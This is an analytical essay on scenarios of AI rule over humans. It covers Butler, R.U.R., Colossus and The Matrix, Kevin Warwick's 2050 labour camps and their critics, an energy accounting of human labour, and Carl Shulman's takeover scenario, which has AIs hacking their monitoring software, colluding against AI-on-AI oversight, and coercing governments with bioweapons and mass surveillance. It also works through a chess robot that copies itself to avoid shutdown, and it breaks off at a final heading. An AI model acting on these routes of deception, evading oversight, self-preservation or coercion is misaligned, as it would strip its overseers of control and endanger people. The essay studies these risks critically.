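# Scenarios of AI rule over humans through labour camps and automated control, and how plausible they are

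## What these scenarios claim and how to judge them

Scenarios of AI rule describe futures in which machines, or a few people who command machines, hold power over everyone else and use it to confine people or make them work. Most of these scenarios are fiction, but a few come from scientists and forecasters who meant them as warnings. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, gave the most literal warning, which described machine-run labour camps in 2050. Parts of these scenarios already exist. States have run labour camps, police forces use software to pick out suspects, and some employers let software direct their staff. It is much less clear whether a whole scenario could come about, and whether that would take AI systems with goals of their own, human rulers who misuse AI, or both.

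### From Butler to *The Matrix*

The idea of machines ruling people predates the computer. Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, described it in a letter from New Zealand, which The Press printed as *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that develops much faster than plants and animals do. Usefulness to people plays the part of natural selection. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive them to extinction. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. Eventually, he predicts, machines will be the superior race, and people will be the "patient slaves" who feed them, repair them and build their young. People will then be to machines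 what horses and dogs are now to people.

Butler expected the machines to treat their slaves well because they could not reproduce without human help. They would look after people as a farmer looks after stock, and people might even live better than in their present "wild state". He allowed that machines might one day reproduce by themselves. Machinery was already helping to make machinery in 1863, but he thought that day remote. If it came, his reason for expecting good treatment would no longer apply.

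The letter ends, half in jest, with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler argues that anyone who calls this impossible has admitted that the servitude has begun. But dependence becomes bondage only when someone or something can get its way by threatening to withdraw what people depend on. People could not give up farming either, yet they are not enslaved by their crops, and a steam engine could not make such a threat. Butler later developed the argument in part of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose inhabitants ban machinery. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing referred to the novel when he said that machines should at some stage be expected to take control.

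Later writers changed what the machines want people for. In Karel Capek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, artificial workers kill everyone except a builder named Alquist. They spare him because he works with his hands, and they order him to build for them. The humanoids in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) want no work from anyone. They are built to serve people and guard them from harm, so they take over every task, forbid every risk and operate on the brains of those who resist.

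In D F Jones's 1966 novel and the film that followed it, Colossus is a computer in charge of American nuclear weapons. It joins up with its Soviet counterpart, and after an attempt to cut the link between them, the two launch nuclear strikes and hold both populations hostage (The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Colossus, the Forbin Project*). Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, has no use for people. In dialogue quoted in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, it classes all humans as a threat, and most survivors of its nuclear war end up in camps "for orderly disposal". The machines of *The Matrix* farm humans as living batteries, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction puts it in *Matrix, The*, and keep them in a simulation of the year 1999.

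### The terms

An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against the wishes of the people who were meant to control them. Colossus is a clear fictional case, because its makers still give it orders at the end and it ignores them.

*Misaligned AI* means an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Colossus is also an example. Its makers wanted it to prevent war, and it does, but the magazine Strange Horizons points out that peace on those terms requires absolute power over humanity, the species most given to war. Nobody had asked for that. A misaligned system does not have to take anything over. A chatbot that flatters its users when its developers wanted honest answers is misaligned in a small way, and it has no means or opportunity to rule anyone.

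In *human misuse*, people deliberately use obedient AI systems to dominate other people. One of the two dangers can follow the other, since a ruler might use AI to build a system of control and then lose command of it.

*Automated control* means that software or robots do the watching, deciding, directing or punishing that human officials, guards and foremen used to do, regardless of who benefits. It includes both Skynet's patrol machines and the program that an ordinary employer uses to tell restaurant staff what to do next in Marshall Brain's story *Manna*.

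*Forced labour* is work done under threat of punishment and not offered voluntarily, and a *labour camp* is a place where people are confined and made to work. These definitions are narrower than everyday talk of slavery, and under them labour camps hardly appear in the best-known stories of AI rule. Butler's "slaves" look after the machines because it is their "business and interest" to do so, and he mentions no penalty for stopping. The people in *The Matrix* do no work in the ordinary sense. Skynet's camps exist to kill people, whatever labour goes on inside them. Capek comes closest to forced labour, but with only one worker. Colossus also demands that its designer, Charles Forbin, build larger computers, and according to RetroZap's *Colossus*, Forbin answers "never".

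### Three questions for every case

*Who wants the control?* It may be an AI, a human ruler, or nobody. In the five later stories it is always a machine, whereas the labour camps of history had human rulers. In Butler's letter nobody seeks control. His machines feel no ambition, and the people who improve them each want some ordinary advantage, such as a better watch or a stronger engine.

The answer matters because the scenarios need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Training an AI system to obey protects against an AI that would otherwise seize power, but it also gives a would-be dictator a better tool, one that carries out orders without hesitation. If nobody in particular wants the outcome, there is no plotter to stop, so the remedy is to change the incentives that make each small step worthwhile.

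*What does the ruler want people for?* It may want them for work, as hostages, or to punish, or it may have no use for them. A ruler that wants work must keep workers alive and fit enough to do it, and loses its reason for keeping them once something else can do the work with fewer resources. Hostages only have to be alive and matter to someone else. Colossus, for example, can threaten cities because there are still governments that care about the cities and can carry out its orders.

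Punishment as an end in itself is rarer. In Harlan Ellison's 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a computer keeps the last five people alive to torment them, a scenario that depends on a machine that hates people. Stephen Hawking thought malice was the wrong thing to fear, and compared a dangerous AI to an engineer on a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without bearing the ants any grudge. An AI system of that kind has no reason to build a camp or feed the people in it, so anyone who predicts camps needs to explain what the camps would produce.

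Capek's robots show a problem with that account, because they are themselves the labour force. Their manifesto, as summarised in Seton Hill University's *RUR*, orders the extermination of humanity and says that work must not cease. A year later they have dug a billion tons of coal and have run out of room for what they make. They have enough workers and lack only the formula for making more robots, which burned before the massacre.

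The scenarios keep people captive through guards, surveillance, dependence or persuasion. Skynet uses patrol machines and brands its prisoners with a laser. The humanoids begin by offering their services free, then replace police officers and bank tellers and put their competitors out of business. By the time anyone wants to be rid of them, they run everything. Colossus rules by threat but expects, according to RetroZap, that people will come to respect and even love it. In *The Matrix*, most captives do not know they are captive, so the machines need far fewer guards.

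In the epilogue of *R.U.R.*, the robots' hold over Alquist fails. The robots are dying out: eight million have died that year, and within twenty years none will be left. They tell Alquist that silence is punishable with death, and he replies that they should kill him. They immediately offer him the whole earth instead. A threat to kill has little force against the only person who might be able to help them, and less if he is ready to die. The bribe fails too, because Alquist is a builder who does not know the formula for making robots, and fear and reward can make a person try harder but cannot give him knowledge he never had.

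### Why a vivid story is less probable than its outline

Suppose that someone predicts the following. AI systems gain decisive power; they still need human labour; they take it by force instead of paying for it; they confine the workers in camps; and all this is in place by 2050. Give each of the five details a probability of 50%, purely for illustration, and suppose that they are independent, so that learning whether one is true leaves the odds of the others where they were. The probability of the whole story is then

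0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3%, one chance in 32. The bare outline, that AI systems gain decisive power, is still at 50%.

Real details are seldom independent. For instance, an AI system that needs labour and will not pay for it may well use camps. The correct rule is to multiply the probability of the first detail by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given both, and so on. If the first detail has a probability of 50% and each later one has a probability of 80% given those before it, the story has a probability of about 20%. That is much higher than 3% but still well below the probability of the outline. Adding a detail can only lower a story's probability or leave it unchanged.

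Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A fuller description hangs together better, and people take the coherence for likelihood. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also describes a "good story bias" in favour of scenarios that make a good plot. A scenario with camps, guards and a specific date makes a better film than one in which humans slowly lose influence over several decades.

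By the same arithmetic, critics who disprove one detailed scenario should not conclude that AI systems are much less likely to hold decisive power. In the simple example, five yes-or-no details can combine in 32 equally likely ways, and AI systems hold decisive power in 16 of them, or 50%. Ruling out the one combination in which all five details are true leaves 31, and AI systems hold power in 15 of those, or 48%, a drop of less than two percentage points.

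People can also make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough steps. Ten steps at 50% each leave about one chance in a thousand, and a historian could make most past wars look unlikely in the same way. The mistake is to treat connected steps as independent and ignore other possible routes to the same outcome.

Defenders of detailed scenarios also reply that the details were never the point. If somebody claims that machines could not hold people captive, one workable route refutes the claim, even if events would never follow that route. *The Matrix* is a good test of this reply because its best-known detail is wrong. In the speech that Library of Social Science reproduces in *The Matrix (1999)*, the rebel leader Morpheus says that a human body generates more electricity than a 120-volt battery and over 25,000 BTUs of heat. Volts do not measure energy, and he does not say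 how long the body takes to produce the heat. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, so 25,000 BTUs is about three days of body heat. All of it comes from food, and the machines would get more energy by burning the food. Morpheus also says that the machines have "a form of fusion", which is a power source that needs no people.

The battery story therefore fails to explain why the machines keep people. The simulation still makes sense as a means of control, because captives who mistake their prison for the world need little guarding, whatever the machines use them for. Some viewers have proposed fixing the story by having the machines use human brains as processors.

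The reply has a limit, though. A mechanism in a story works because the author says it does. Colossus can coerce two superpowers because Jones gave it the missiles and left nobody able to switch it off. Judging how likely a government is to do the same requires evidence from outside the story, such as a real institution that held people in the way described, a calculation of what doing so would cost, or an experiment on an existing AI system.

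## Kevin Warwick's labour camps of 2050

Kevin Warwick gave reasons for expecting machines to run labour camps. His field, cybernetics, is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and his group at the University of Reading in England built small wheeled robots that learned to steer around obstacles. He described the camps in "In the Year 2050", the second chapter of his book *In the Mind of the Machine* (1998). The wording and details given here come from parts of the chapter that Jim Fehlinger (1999) typed out in a mailing-list message headed *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*.

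### Life and death in the camps

In Warwick's 2050, machines rule the world and keep many people as general labourers. People can follow orders given in a very small vocabulary, though slowly by machine standards, and they can work on rough ground and climb into irregularly shaped spaces. The machines choose labourers at birth and put them to work at 12. They do hard physical work for almost 16 hours a day, with short breaks for feeding, and travel to a "gulag-like" camp to sleep. The camp has hardly any artificial light and only enough heat to keep them alive. Labourers are at their best at about 18. By 27 or 28 most are worn out and are sent to the incinerator, though a few strong ones last into their early thirties. The machines also incinerate labourers who fall fairly seriously ill or whose jobs younger people could do much better.

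The machines also castrate the labourers to remove their sex drive, and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. There is much less need for guards after this surgery, since a person who cannot get angry or think abstractly is unlikely to organise an escape. Escapees would also have few places to go. A few "wild humans" survive, mostly underground, because the machines occasionally release poison gas over whole regions to kill anyone living there.

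The gassing resembles pest control more than hunting. In a later chapter, Warwick suggests that machines might hunt people for sport and stage gladiatorial fights, according to A. M. Andrew (1999), who reviewed *In the Mind of the Machine* for the journal *Kybernetes*. Andrew calls the 2050 chapter a "worst-case" scenario. Warwick was sometimes less guarded. In 1995 he said only that a machine takeover was possible and might begin by the end of the 21st century, but by 1997 he was telling newspaper readers to be ready for a life of slavery. The 1998 book put the takeover between 10 and about 50 years away.

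He also proposed remedies. Salon's *Professor cyborg*, the 1999 profile that set off the mailing-list discussion, describes his plan to connect human brains to computers so that people could keep up. According to the bookseller World of Books, his book *In the Mind of the Machine* calls for an anti-proliferation treaty. In April 1998 he put the problem to a brainstorming session in London. One suggestion, according to an account passed on by a mailing-list user called Spudboy100 (2002), was a peace treaty that would give the robots the moon.

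### From intelligence to domination

Warwick argues from the way people treat animals. "How do we treat other animals that are less intelligent than ourselves?" he asked a scientific meeting in 1995, according to *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995). In his view, people are not kind to less intelligent animals, so they cannot rely on kindness from machines that are cleverer than they are.

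He filled in the steps two years later in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He argues that people must owe their dominant position to intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. Machines will become more intelligent than people, he says, partly because a network can spread its decision-making over a wide area. A network that only ran banks and stock exchanges would have limited power over the physical world, so Warwick also imagines a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless aircraft without waiting for a human decision. An intelligent version might fire first, especially if the enemy had a similar system, and neither country could safely switch its own off. People could not switch off the internet either, because they depend on it too much.

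Economic pressure works in the same direction. Andrew cites Warwick's example of computer networks that trade stocks. They pursue a goal and act without human checks because checking would slow them down. A firm that approved every trade would lose money to one that did not.

Andrew also found a flaw in the first step. He notes that for most of the book, Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. This makes it true by definition that more intelligent machines dominate, so Warwick has shown nothing about real machines. Domination does not follow if intelligence instead means skill at solving problems. Warwick himself gives a counterexample when he writes that if a superhuman with a thousand times the normal brain power were born, people could probably drop it in the Thames in the dead of night and sleep soundly. The superhuman would lose because it has no weapons and nobody depends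 on it.

The scenario therefore depends mostly on the claim that people will hand over weapons and essential services. That claim is much stronger. Even if two governments would both prefer to leave people in charge of their missiles, each would gain an advantage by automating if the other didn't, and fall behind by not automating if the other did. Both would then end up with an arrangement that neither wanted. A treaty with inspections could change those incentives, so Warwick's call for one is more useful than his brain implants.

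Andrew doubts that the handover would be enough for machines to take over. Warwick compares a machine with an unaided human brain, but a breakaway group of machines would face people aided by machines that still obeyed them. This makes takeover look less likely, provided those machines kept obeying. If most of them were copies of one design, they could share a fault that made them stop.

### People as livestock

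Even if machines gain power, Warwick still has to explain why they would farm people, and for this he relies on a comparison with how people treat animals. But people have domesticated only a few dozen of the more than 15,000 species of mammals and birds. They mostly ignore the others, clear their habitat or kill them as pests. By Warwick's analogy, the wild humans in their tunnels would be the typical case, so he needs to explain why machines would keep other humans in camps.

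Farmers keep cattle, sheep and hens for meat, milk, wool and eggs, which machines do not eat or wear. The closest match to Warwick's labourers is the draught animal, which people kept for its strength until engines could do the same work more cheaply. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about three million in 1960. The number fell because farmers bought tractors and stopped breeding replacements, not because people became crueller.

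People also make poor draught animals. A horse can start work at about three years old and lives largely on grass, whereas Warwick's labourers need 12 years of feeding before they can work, and they can't live on grass. Because the machines castrate the labourers, they also have to feed other people to produce the next generation.

Livestock farming can also be gentler than Warwick's camps. A passage in the anthology *Philosophers explore The Matrix* (2005) argues that the machines in the film farm people as painlessly as they can, and treat them far better than people treat animals in factory farms. Warwick also compares human captives to livestock, but reaches the opposite conclusion about how they would live. The comparison alone cannot show how captives would be treated, because that depends on what the owner wants from the animal and the resources that kind treatment requires.

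### The energy account

If machines kept people for their strength, the strength would have to be worth more than the food. Assume that a labourer delivers 50 watts of useful mechanical power, averaged over the whole working day. A fit adult can do better than that for a few hours, but Warwick wants almost 16 hours a day for years. The daily output is

16 hours × 50 watts = 800 watt-hours, or 0.8 kWh.

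This would run a 2-kilowatt kettle for 24 minutes.

Muscles turn roughly a quarter of the energy they use into work, so 0.8 kWh of work takes about 3.2 kWh of food. Staying alive takes about another 80 watts, or 1.9 kWh a day. The labourer therefore needs about 5 kWh of food a day, or 4,300 kilocalories, and returns 16% of it as work. A stronger labourer who managed 75 watts would need more food and return 18%. The efficiency of muscle limits any labourer to about 25%.

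Childhood makes the account worse. A labourer who goes to the incinerator at 27 and a half has eaten for 27.5 years and worked for 15.5. If a child eats 2 kWh of food a day on average, the totals are

food: (12 × 365 × 2) + (15.5 × 365 × 5) ≈ 37,000 kWh

work: 15.5 × 365 × 0.8 ≈ 4,500 kWh

The return over a lifetime is about 12%, before counting any food for the parents, heat for the camp or fuel for the incinerator.

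The machines would get more energy from burning the food than from feeding it to labourers. A power station that turned a third of the heat into electricity would get about 1.7 kWh from a labourer's daily 5 kWh of food, roughly twice what the labourer delivers. Replacing the crops with solar panels would yield even more. Crops store at most about 1% of the sunlight that falls on a field as food, while an ordinary solar panel converts about 20% into electricity. Because the labourer also loses most of the energy in the food, the panel yields more than a hundred times as much useful energy from the same land.

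People are a poor source of energy however hard they are worked. If the machines required only 10 hours a day and let people work until they were 50, each labourer would deliver 0.5 kWh a day for about 3.9 kWh of food, and the return over a lifetime, childhood included, would be about 11%. That is slightly worse than the return from Warwick's 16-hour days, because people still need food while they rest.

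Muscle power therefore cannot be the reason to keep people, but dexterity might be. Someone who crawls through a collapsed tunnel to reconnect a cable does very little mechanical work. The value lies in reaching the cable and joining the right wires. For that kind of job, 5 kWh a day is not much energy, about as much as 1.3 kilograms of wheat contains. Warwick himself mentions rough ground and awkward spaces, so he had a reasonable explanation available, at least until robots can do such jobs more efficiently.

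Warwick gives the machines a reason to want skilled manual workers, but the rest of his scenario has them run the camps as if they only wanted brute strength. Repairs in unfamiliar places take judgement, and the machines have cut abstract thought out of their workers' brains. The workers also work almost every waking hour, and tired people make mistakes. Skilled work benefits from experience, yet the machines send the workers to the incinerator before they are 30.

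### The same account for *The Matrix*

The captives in *The Matrix* lie still, so they deliver no mechanical work at all. Their 100 watts or so of body heat comes to 2.4 kWh a day, and the heat is of poor quality. An engine can turn heat into work only by letting it flow from something warm to something cooler, and a body at 37°C is not much warmer than its surroundings. In a room at 20°C the theoretical limit is

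(310 − 293) / 310 ≈ 5.5%,

with both temperatures in kelvins, the scale that starts at absolute zero. A perfect engine would get 0.13 kWh a day from each captive, about a sixth of what Warwick's labourer delivers. Drawing electricity straight from the body would be no better, as the Spanish popular science magazine Mètode explains, because it would take energy that the heart and other organs need. Mètode advises the machines to buy solar panels.

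The film has two other sources of energy. The machines feed the dead to the living, and the astronomer and novelist Mike Brotherton (2009) assumes about 100 pounds of meat per corpse, which would feed one resting captive for five or six weeks. Morpheus also mentions fusion, which Brotherton notes the machines would do better to use directly.

Some attempts to repair the plot give the machines a different motive. In *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* (2017), David A. Wheeler proposes that the machines' own laws forbid genocide, and that calling people a power source lets them keep humanity alive and avoid a civil war among themselves. The energy would then be only a pretext, which at least explains why the machines run a power plant that loses energy. Using the captives' brains as computers is a less convincing motive. Nick Bostrom notes in *Why Make a Matrix?*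 that if the aim is a simulated world with minds in it, simulating the brains too would be more efficient than keeping bodies in pods.

### Why should the villains be machines?

A few hours after Fehlinger posted his extracts, Hal Finney (1999), a programmer later known for his early part in Bitcoin, replied that the scenario "smacks of racism". He invited readers to replace "machines" with an ethnic group and see how the prediction sounded. People had run all the camps in history, he argued, working the prisoners and killing those who were no longer useful. He thought a future dictatorship that did the same was at least as plausible as Warwick's machines and had far more precedent. He considered it equally likely that people would enslave intelligent machines and destroy them when they wore out.

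The charge of racism is weak. Human groups share the same evolved emotions and needs, which is one reason claims that a whole group is villainous are false as well as offensive. A machine's motives depend on its design, so a claim about them may be true of one machine and false of another. The historical record is also weak evidence against machine rulers, since no machine has yet been in a position to run a camp.

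Finney's objection is stronger when he asks why machines would run labour camps. Warwick's only evidence that a dominant intelligence would behave this way is that humans do, but his scenario has no human rulers. A human dictator may want forced labour because free workers refuse the job, and may want camps to frighten everyone outside them. Warwick's machines have no such political motives. The evidence for camps therefore supports scenarios of human misuse of AI more than scenarios of machine takeover.

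### Desire does not come with intelligence

In a review for the magazine *Cryonics* (1999), Thomas Donaldson called Warwick's argument for a robot takeover "almost laughable". He wrote that the most intelligent people do not run countries or companies, and that no scientist with a Nobel prize had ever led a nation. Romans owned educated Greek slaves who taught their children and advised emperors, but none of those slaves took control. Donaldson argued that robots would need a desire to take over, which does not come automatically with intelligence. Their builders would choose their desires, and so would control them more firmly than any Roman controlled a slave. The builders could also require a robot to consult them before it acted outside a limited area.

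The history is less reassuring than Donaldson suggests. The Mamluks were enslaved soldiers whom the rulers of Egypt bought, trained and armed, and in 1250 they took the throne. They did not need to be cleverer than their masters, because they had the weapons. The Mamluks are a better precedent for Warwick's automated missiles than the Greek tutors are.

Donaldson was right about desire, and later writers on AI risk agree with him. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom calls the idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. But under his second thesis, instrumental convergence, systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. A robot may therefore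 seek power even though nobody gave it a desire to.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is switched off. He later remarked, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while some adults in his audiences went red in the face.

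Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot expects to play 10,000 more games if it stays on, and none if its owner shuts it down for good. It could hide a copy of its program on another computer, which would take the time of 10 games and lower the chance of a permanent end to its chess by one percentage point. The copy would save an expected 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 games for the 10 lost, so a robot that cares only about the number of games will make it. When John Grigg (1999) summarised Donaldson's review for the mailing list, he found it reassuring but wondered whether AI might somehow develop malevolence towards humanity. The chess robot would copy itself without any malevolence or fear of death.

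Donaldson could answer that a sensible designer would give the robot other desires, such as a wish to obey its owner that outweighs its wish to play. That would work if designers could reliably instil the desires they intended. Donaldson thought they could, and added in brackets that this was presumably true even of neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and on which today's leading AI systems are built. Developers train such a system towards the behaviour they want and then have to test what it has learned, so most of the present problem of misaligned AI concerns whether Donaldson's assumption about neural networks is true.

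How many goals favour seeking power is also disputed. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. He imagined a rational agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices it would tend to make. He concluded that people should not give better than even odds that its choices would promote its survival or help it acquire resources, though he found some bias towards choices that keep more options open. Critics reply that his models leave out the actions that matter most, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. Money is useful to the chess robot for that reason. Neither side's result applies directly to real systems, because their developers do not pick goals at random. But many ordinary goals are easier to achieve with more time and resources, and that is enough to answer Donaldson.

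Drives for self-preservation and resources would not be enough to lead a machine to build Warwick's camps. A machine that aims to keep running has a reason to stop people from switching it off, but it could do that by hiding from them, persuading them, threatening them or killing them. If it seeks land and energy, people are in the way, and a camp full of people still uses both. Only a machine that needs human work has a reason to keep workers, and even then it does not have to use force. The chess robot in Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) tries to get money and hire human tutors. It would have a reason to lock them up only if guarding them cost less than paying them and they taught as well in captivity.

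## Carl Shulman's takeover through threats, bargains and surveillance

AI systems might take power without building labour camps. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described one way this could happen in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs first gain control of the software that is supposed to restrain them. They then threaten and bargain with governments, and human factions end up doing much of the work of subjugating everyone else. He put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

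The AIs in this scenario are misaligned, and Shulman explains in the first half of the interview how that could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding answers that human judges like, but the judges make mistakes. For example, many people insist on the wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. On such questions, a system that always tells the truth earns less reward than one that is honest only when a lie would be caught. The two systems behave alike in almost every test. Shulman compares the developers to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and found out what they were like when he had no power left.

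### Losing control of the software

Developers restrain an AI system with software that adjusts it during training, inspects its inner workings, and checks what it does on the internet. Shulman argues that AIs skilled enough at hacking could take over the computers that run this software. If they were also helping to design the next generation of AI, they could leave weaknesses in it to use later. Developers can set one AI to watch another, but that fails if all the AIs work together on a takeover.

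The AIs would do better to stay in the data centres than to escape, because people would keep supplying them with electricity, chips and new machinery. The developers would still get good test results and believe they had solved the problem.

After that, the AIs might only need to wait. Governments that distrust each other would build automated factories and robot armies for fear of falling behind, and eventually the armies would disobey an order. Warwick's argument about automated missiles assumes the same rivalry, but his governments knowingly give up the decision to fire, while Shulman's think they have kept it.

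Some AIs would have reasons to hurry, because their developers might replace them with a newer model or somebody might discover the plot. But an AI that acts before there are enough robots needs human help, which it has to get through threats or bargains.

### Threats and offers

The main threat in the scenario is a man-made pandemic. Shulman chooses biological weapons because they depend more on knowledge and less on heavy industry than nuclear weapons do. A government that bombed the data centres would then risk the deaths of most of its citizens. Patel objected that a government should accept even that rather than lose power to the AI for good. Shulman replied that its leaders would compare certain death now with a promise of good treatment that might be true. The AI could also protect people who surrendered, or threaten individual leaders.

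The offers would go mainly to countries behind in AI. An AI could give them the technology to catch up in return for land, workers and equipment. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that each government would fear that another would accept the offer.

This step has a weakness, because the offer itself reveals the AIs' disloyalty. Until then, they have depended on everyone believing they are loyal. A government that receives the offer can show it to rival governments as evidence, and Shulman says later in the same interview that proof of hostile motives would make it much easier for governments to cooperate. The AIs could reduce this risk by posing as a human group, as Patel suggested, or by making the offer only when it was too late to stop them, but the plot would still be easiest to expose during the bargaining.

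The AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them stronger. Shulman recalls a casualty ratio of around 100 to 1 in the opening battles of the American-led wars against Iraq, largely because the American-led side's weapons hit what they aimed at. An ally with much better targeting could soon become too dangerous to attack, and the AI could build its factories in that ally's territory.

People would also be useful to the AI as workers. In the first half of the interview, Shulman told Patel that physical labour would be scarcer than mental labour in an economy full of AI. An untrained person with a phone and a headset could do skilled work, with an AI watching through the camera and explaining each movement. He thinks this could raise the output of low-paid workers five or ten times. These workers would not need to be guarded, because they would earn more than before, at least until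 there were enough robots to replace them.

### The conquistadors

Shulman's historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, two years later. Most of the soldiers in his attack on the city came from local peoples who resented Aztec rule, and Spain gradually subjugated those peoples too. Shulman credits the comparison to an OpenAI employee he does not name. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had made the same argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* before he joined OpenAI, and warned that he was not a historian.

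Historians would add smallpox to the reasons for the Spanish victory. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, an American textbook, gives the epidemic that swept Tenochtitlán in 1521 as much credit as military resources and strategy. Even if nine in ten Aztecs had died, the survivors would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over, as a defender of the analogy could point out. But an army that had also lost most of its commanders and its harvest would have lost more than nine tenths of its strength.

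The correction only partly helps Shulman's critics, because his AIs would be immune to the disease they threatened people with, as most of the Spaniards were to smallpox. The epidemic does undermine the idea that better technology and clever diplomacy were enough by themselves. India, which Patel brought up, supports that idea better, since the British East India Company set Indian kingdoms against one another without the help of a comparable epidemic. But that conquest took about a century, which would give modern governments plenty of time to notice.

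The analogy also leaves out the expeditions that failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés, and four of the men survived.

Cortés depended on his allies to survive, much as AI systems depend on people for electricity. After the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlán in the summer of 1520, his surviving men retreated to their allies in Tlaxcala, who could easily have finished them off. The Tlaxcalans took them in and fed them because they wanted the Aztecs beaten. A government that could switch off an AI might keep it running for a similar reason.

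### Phones in place of guards

Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had defeated a far better armed United States. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in either war but failed to stop small groups from attacking them, partly because law, ethics and reputation limited what they could do. He thinks AI would be especially good at stopping such attacks during an occupation, because it could monitor the cameras and microphones of billions of smartphones.

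He then adds a device from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Everyone would carry one, and an AI could trigger it remotely to kill them. The AI would immediately detect and punish any attempt at rebellion, and would use satellites and other sensors to find anyone without a device. Shulman concludes that there could be no John Connor, the resistance leader in the *Terminator* films, and that people would have to stop the takeover much earlier.

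A ruler with such a device would have little need for camps to hold people. A camp's fence and guards keep prisoners where someone can watch and punish them. With the device, the ruler could do both anywhere, which would make forced labour possible in ordinary homes and workplaces.

Shulman does not explain how eight billion people would come to wear the device. It makes people easy to control once they have it on, but making them put it on already requires control. He assumes that governments have surrendered by then, so their officials could presumably hand it out district by district. That would take time, and people still waiting for theirs would know what was coming. His claim that rebellion is hopeless therefore applies only once everyone is wearing the device.

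### What it would cost to read everyone's speech

Existing agencies collect much more than they read. FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that looks for money laundering, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. AI makes reading cheap, and the cost is easy to estimate.

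Suppose that people speak 16,000 words a day, roughly what a well-known study found in 2007. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Eight billion people would produce

8,000,000,000 × 16,000 / 0.75 ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 tokens a day.

At $0.10 per million tokens, an AI could read transcripts of everyone's speech for about $17 million a day, or $6 billion a year, which is less than 80 cents a year per person. A human reading 250 words a minute would need over an hour to read what one person says in a day, so the same job would take about a billion people working eight hours a day.

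The number of words may be too high. Rajalakshmi (2026), in *Are we talking less?*, reports that the psychologists Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl used the same method on about 2,200 new participants and found an average of 12,700 words a day, which would reduce the bill to about $14 million. But their recordings stop in 2019 and come only from Western countries, and the youngest participants were 10, according to UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?*. The eight billion people in the estimate include babies. Many languages also need more tokens per word than English, which would raise the bill.

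Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) shows that $0.10 is Google's lowest price and applies to an older, small model. Google charges $0.25 or $0.30 for text on its newer small models, and half that for work that can wait. Google Cloud lists a price of $4 from December 2026 for the much more capable Gemini 4 Argon.

| Price per million tokens | Cost of reading 1.7 × 10^14 tokens a day |
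|---|---|
| $0.10 | $17 million |
| $0.30 | $51 million |
| $4.00 | $680 million |

The most expensive model would not have to read small talk. If the cheapest model read everything and passed the most suspicious 1% to the most expensive one, this second check would add only about $7 million a day to the cost.

These figures cover only reading text, after somebody has collected and transcribed the speech. Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio in its speech models. If an AI listened directly to 16 waking hours a day, it would process 1.4 million tokens per person instead of 21,000, and at $0.30 per million the total would be about $3.5 billion a day. Phones could transcribe the speech and avoid most of that cost, though not everyone has a phone. An AI looking for plots might also have to reread old conversations, and rereading the past month's speech every day would multiply the reading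 cost by 30.

Dwarkesh Podcast's essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026) estimates that an AI could look at one frame every ten seconds from all 100 million security cameras in the United States for about $30 billion a year. That is five times the cost of reading the whole world's speech at the same price per token. China has over 600 million cameras, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), so the same monitoring there would cost about $190 billion a year. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay predicts that the price of a given level of ability will fall tenfold every year, but Google's lowest price is still the $0.10 that the essay used, so simple reading has not become cheaper from Google.

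Enforcement would cost extra, but its mistakes might matter more than the expense. If the AI wrongly identified just one person in a million as a rebel each day, it would kill 8,000 innocent people a day with Shulman's device, or about 3 million a year. A ruler that needed workers would be losing them for no benefit. Survivors would also have less reason to obey, because obedience would not keep them safe. The AI could check each case more carefully, but that would give real rebels more time to act.

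### Supply chains and rival AIs

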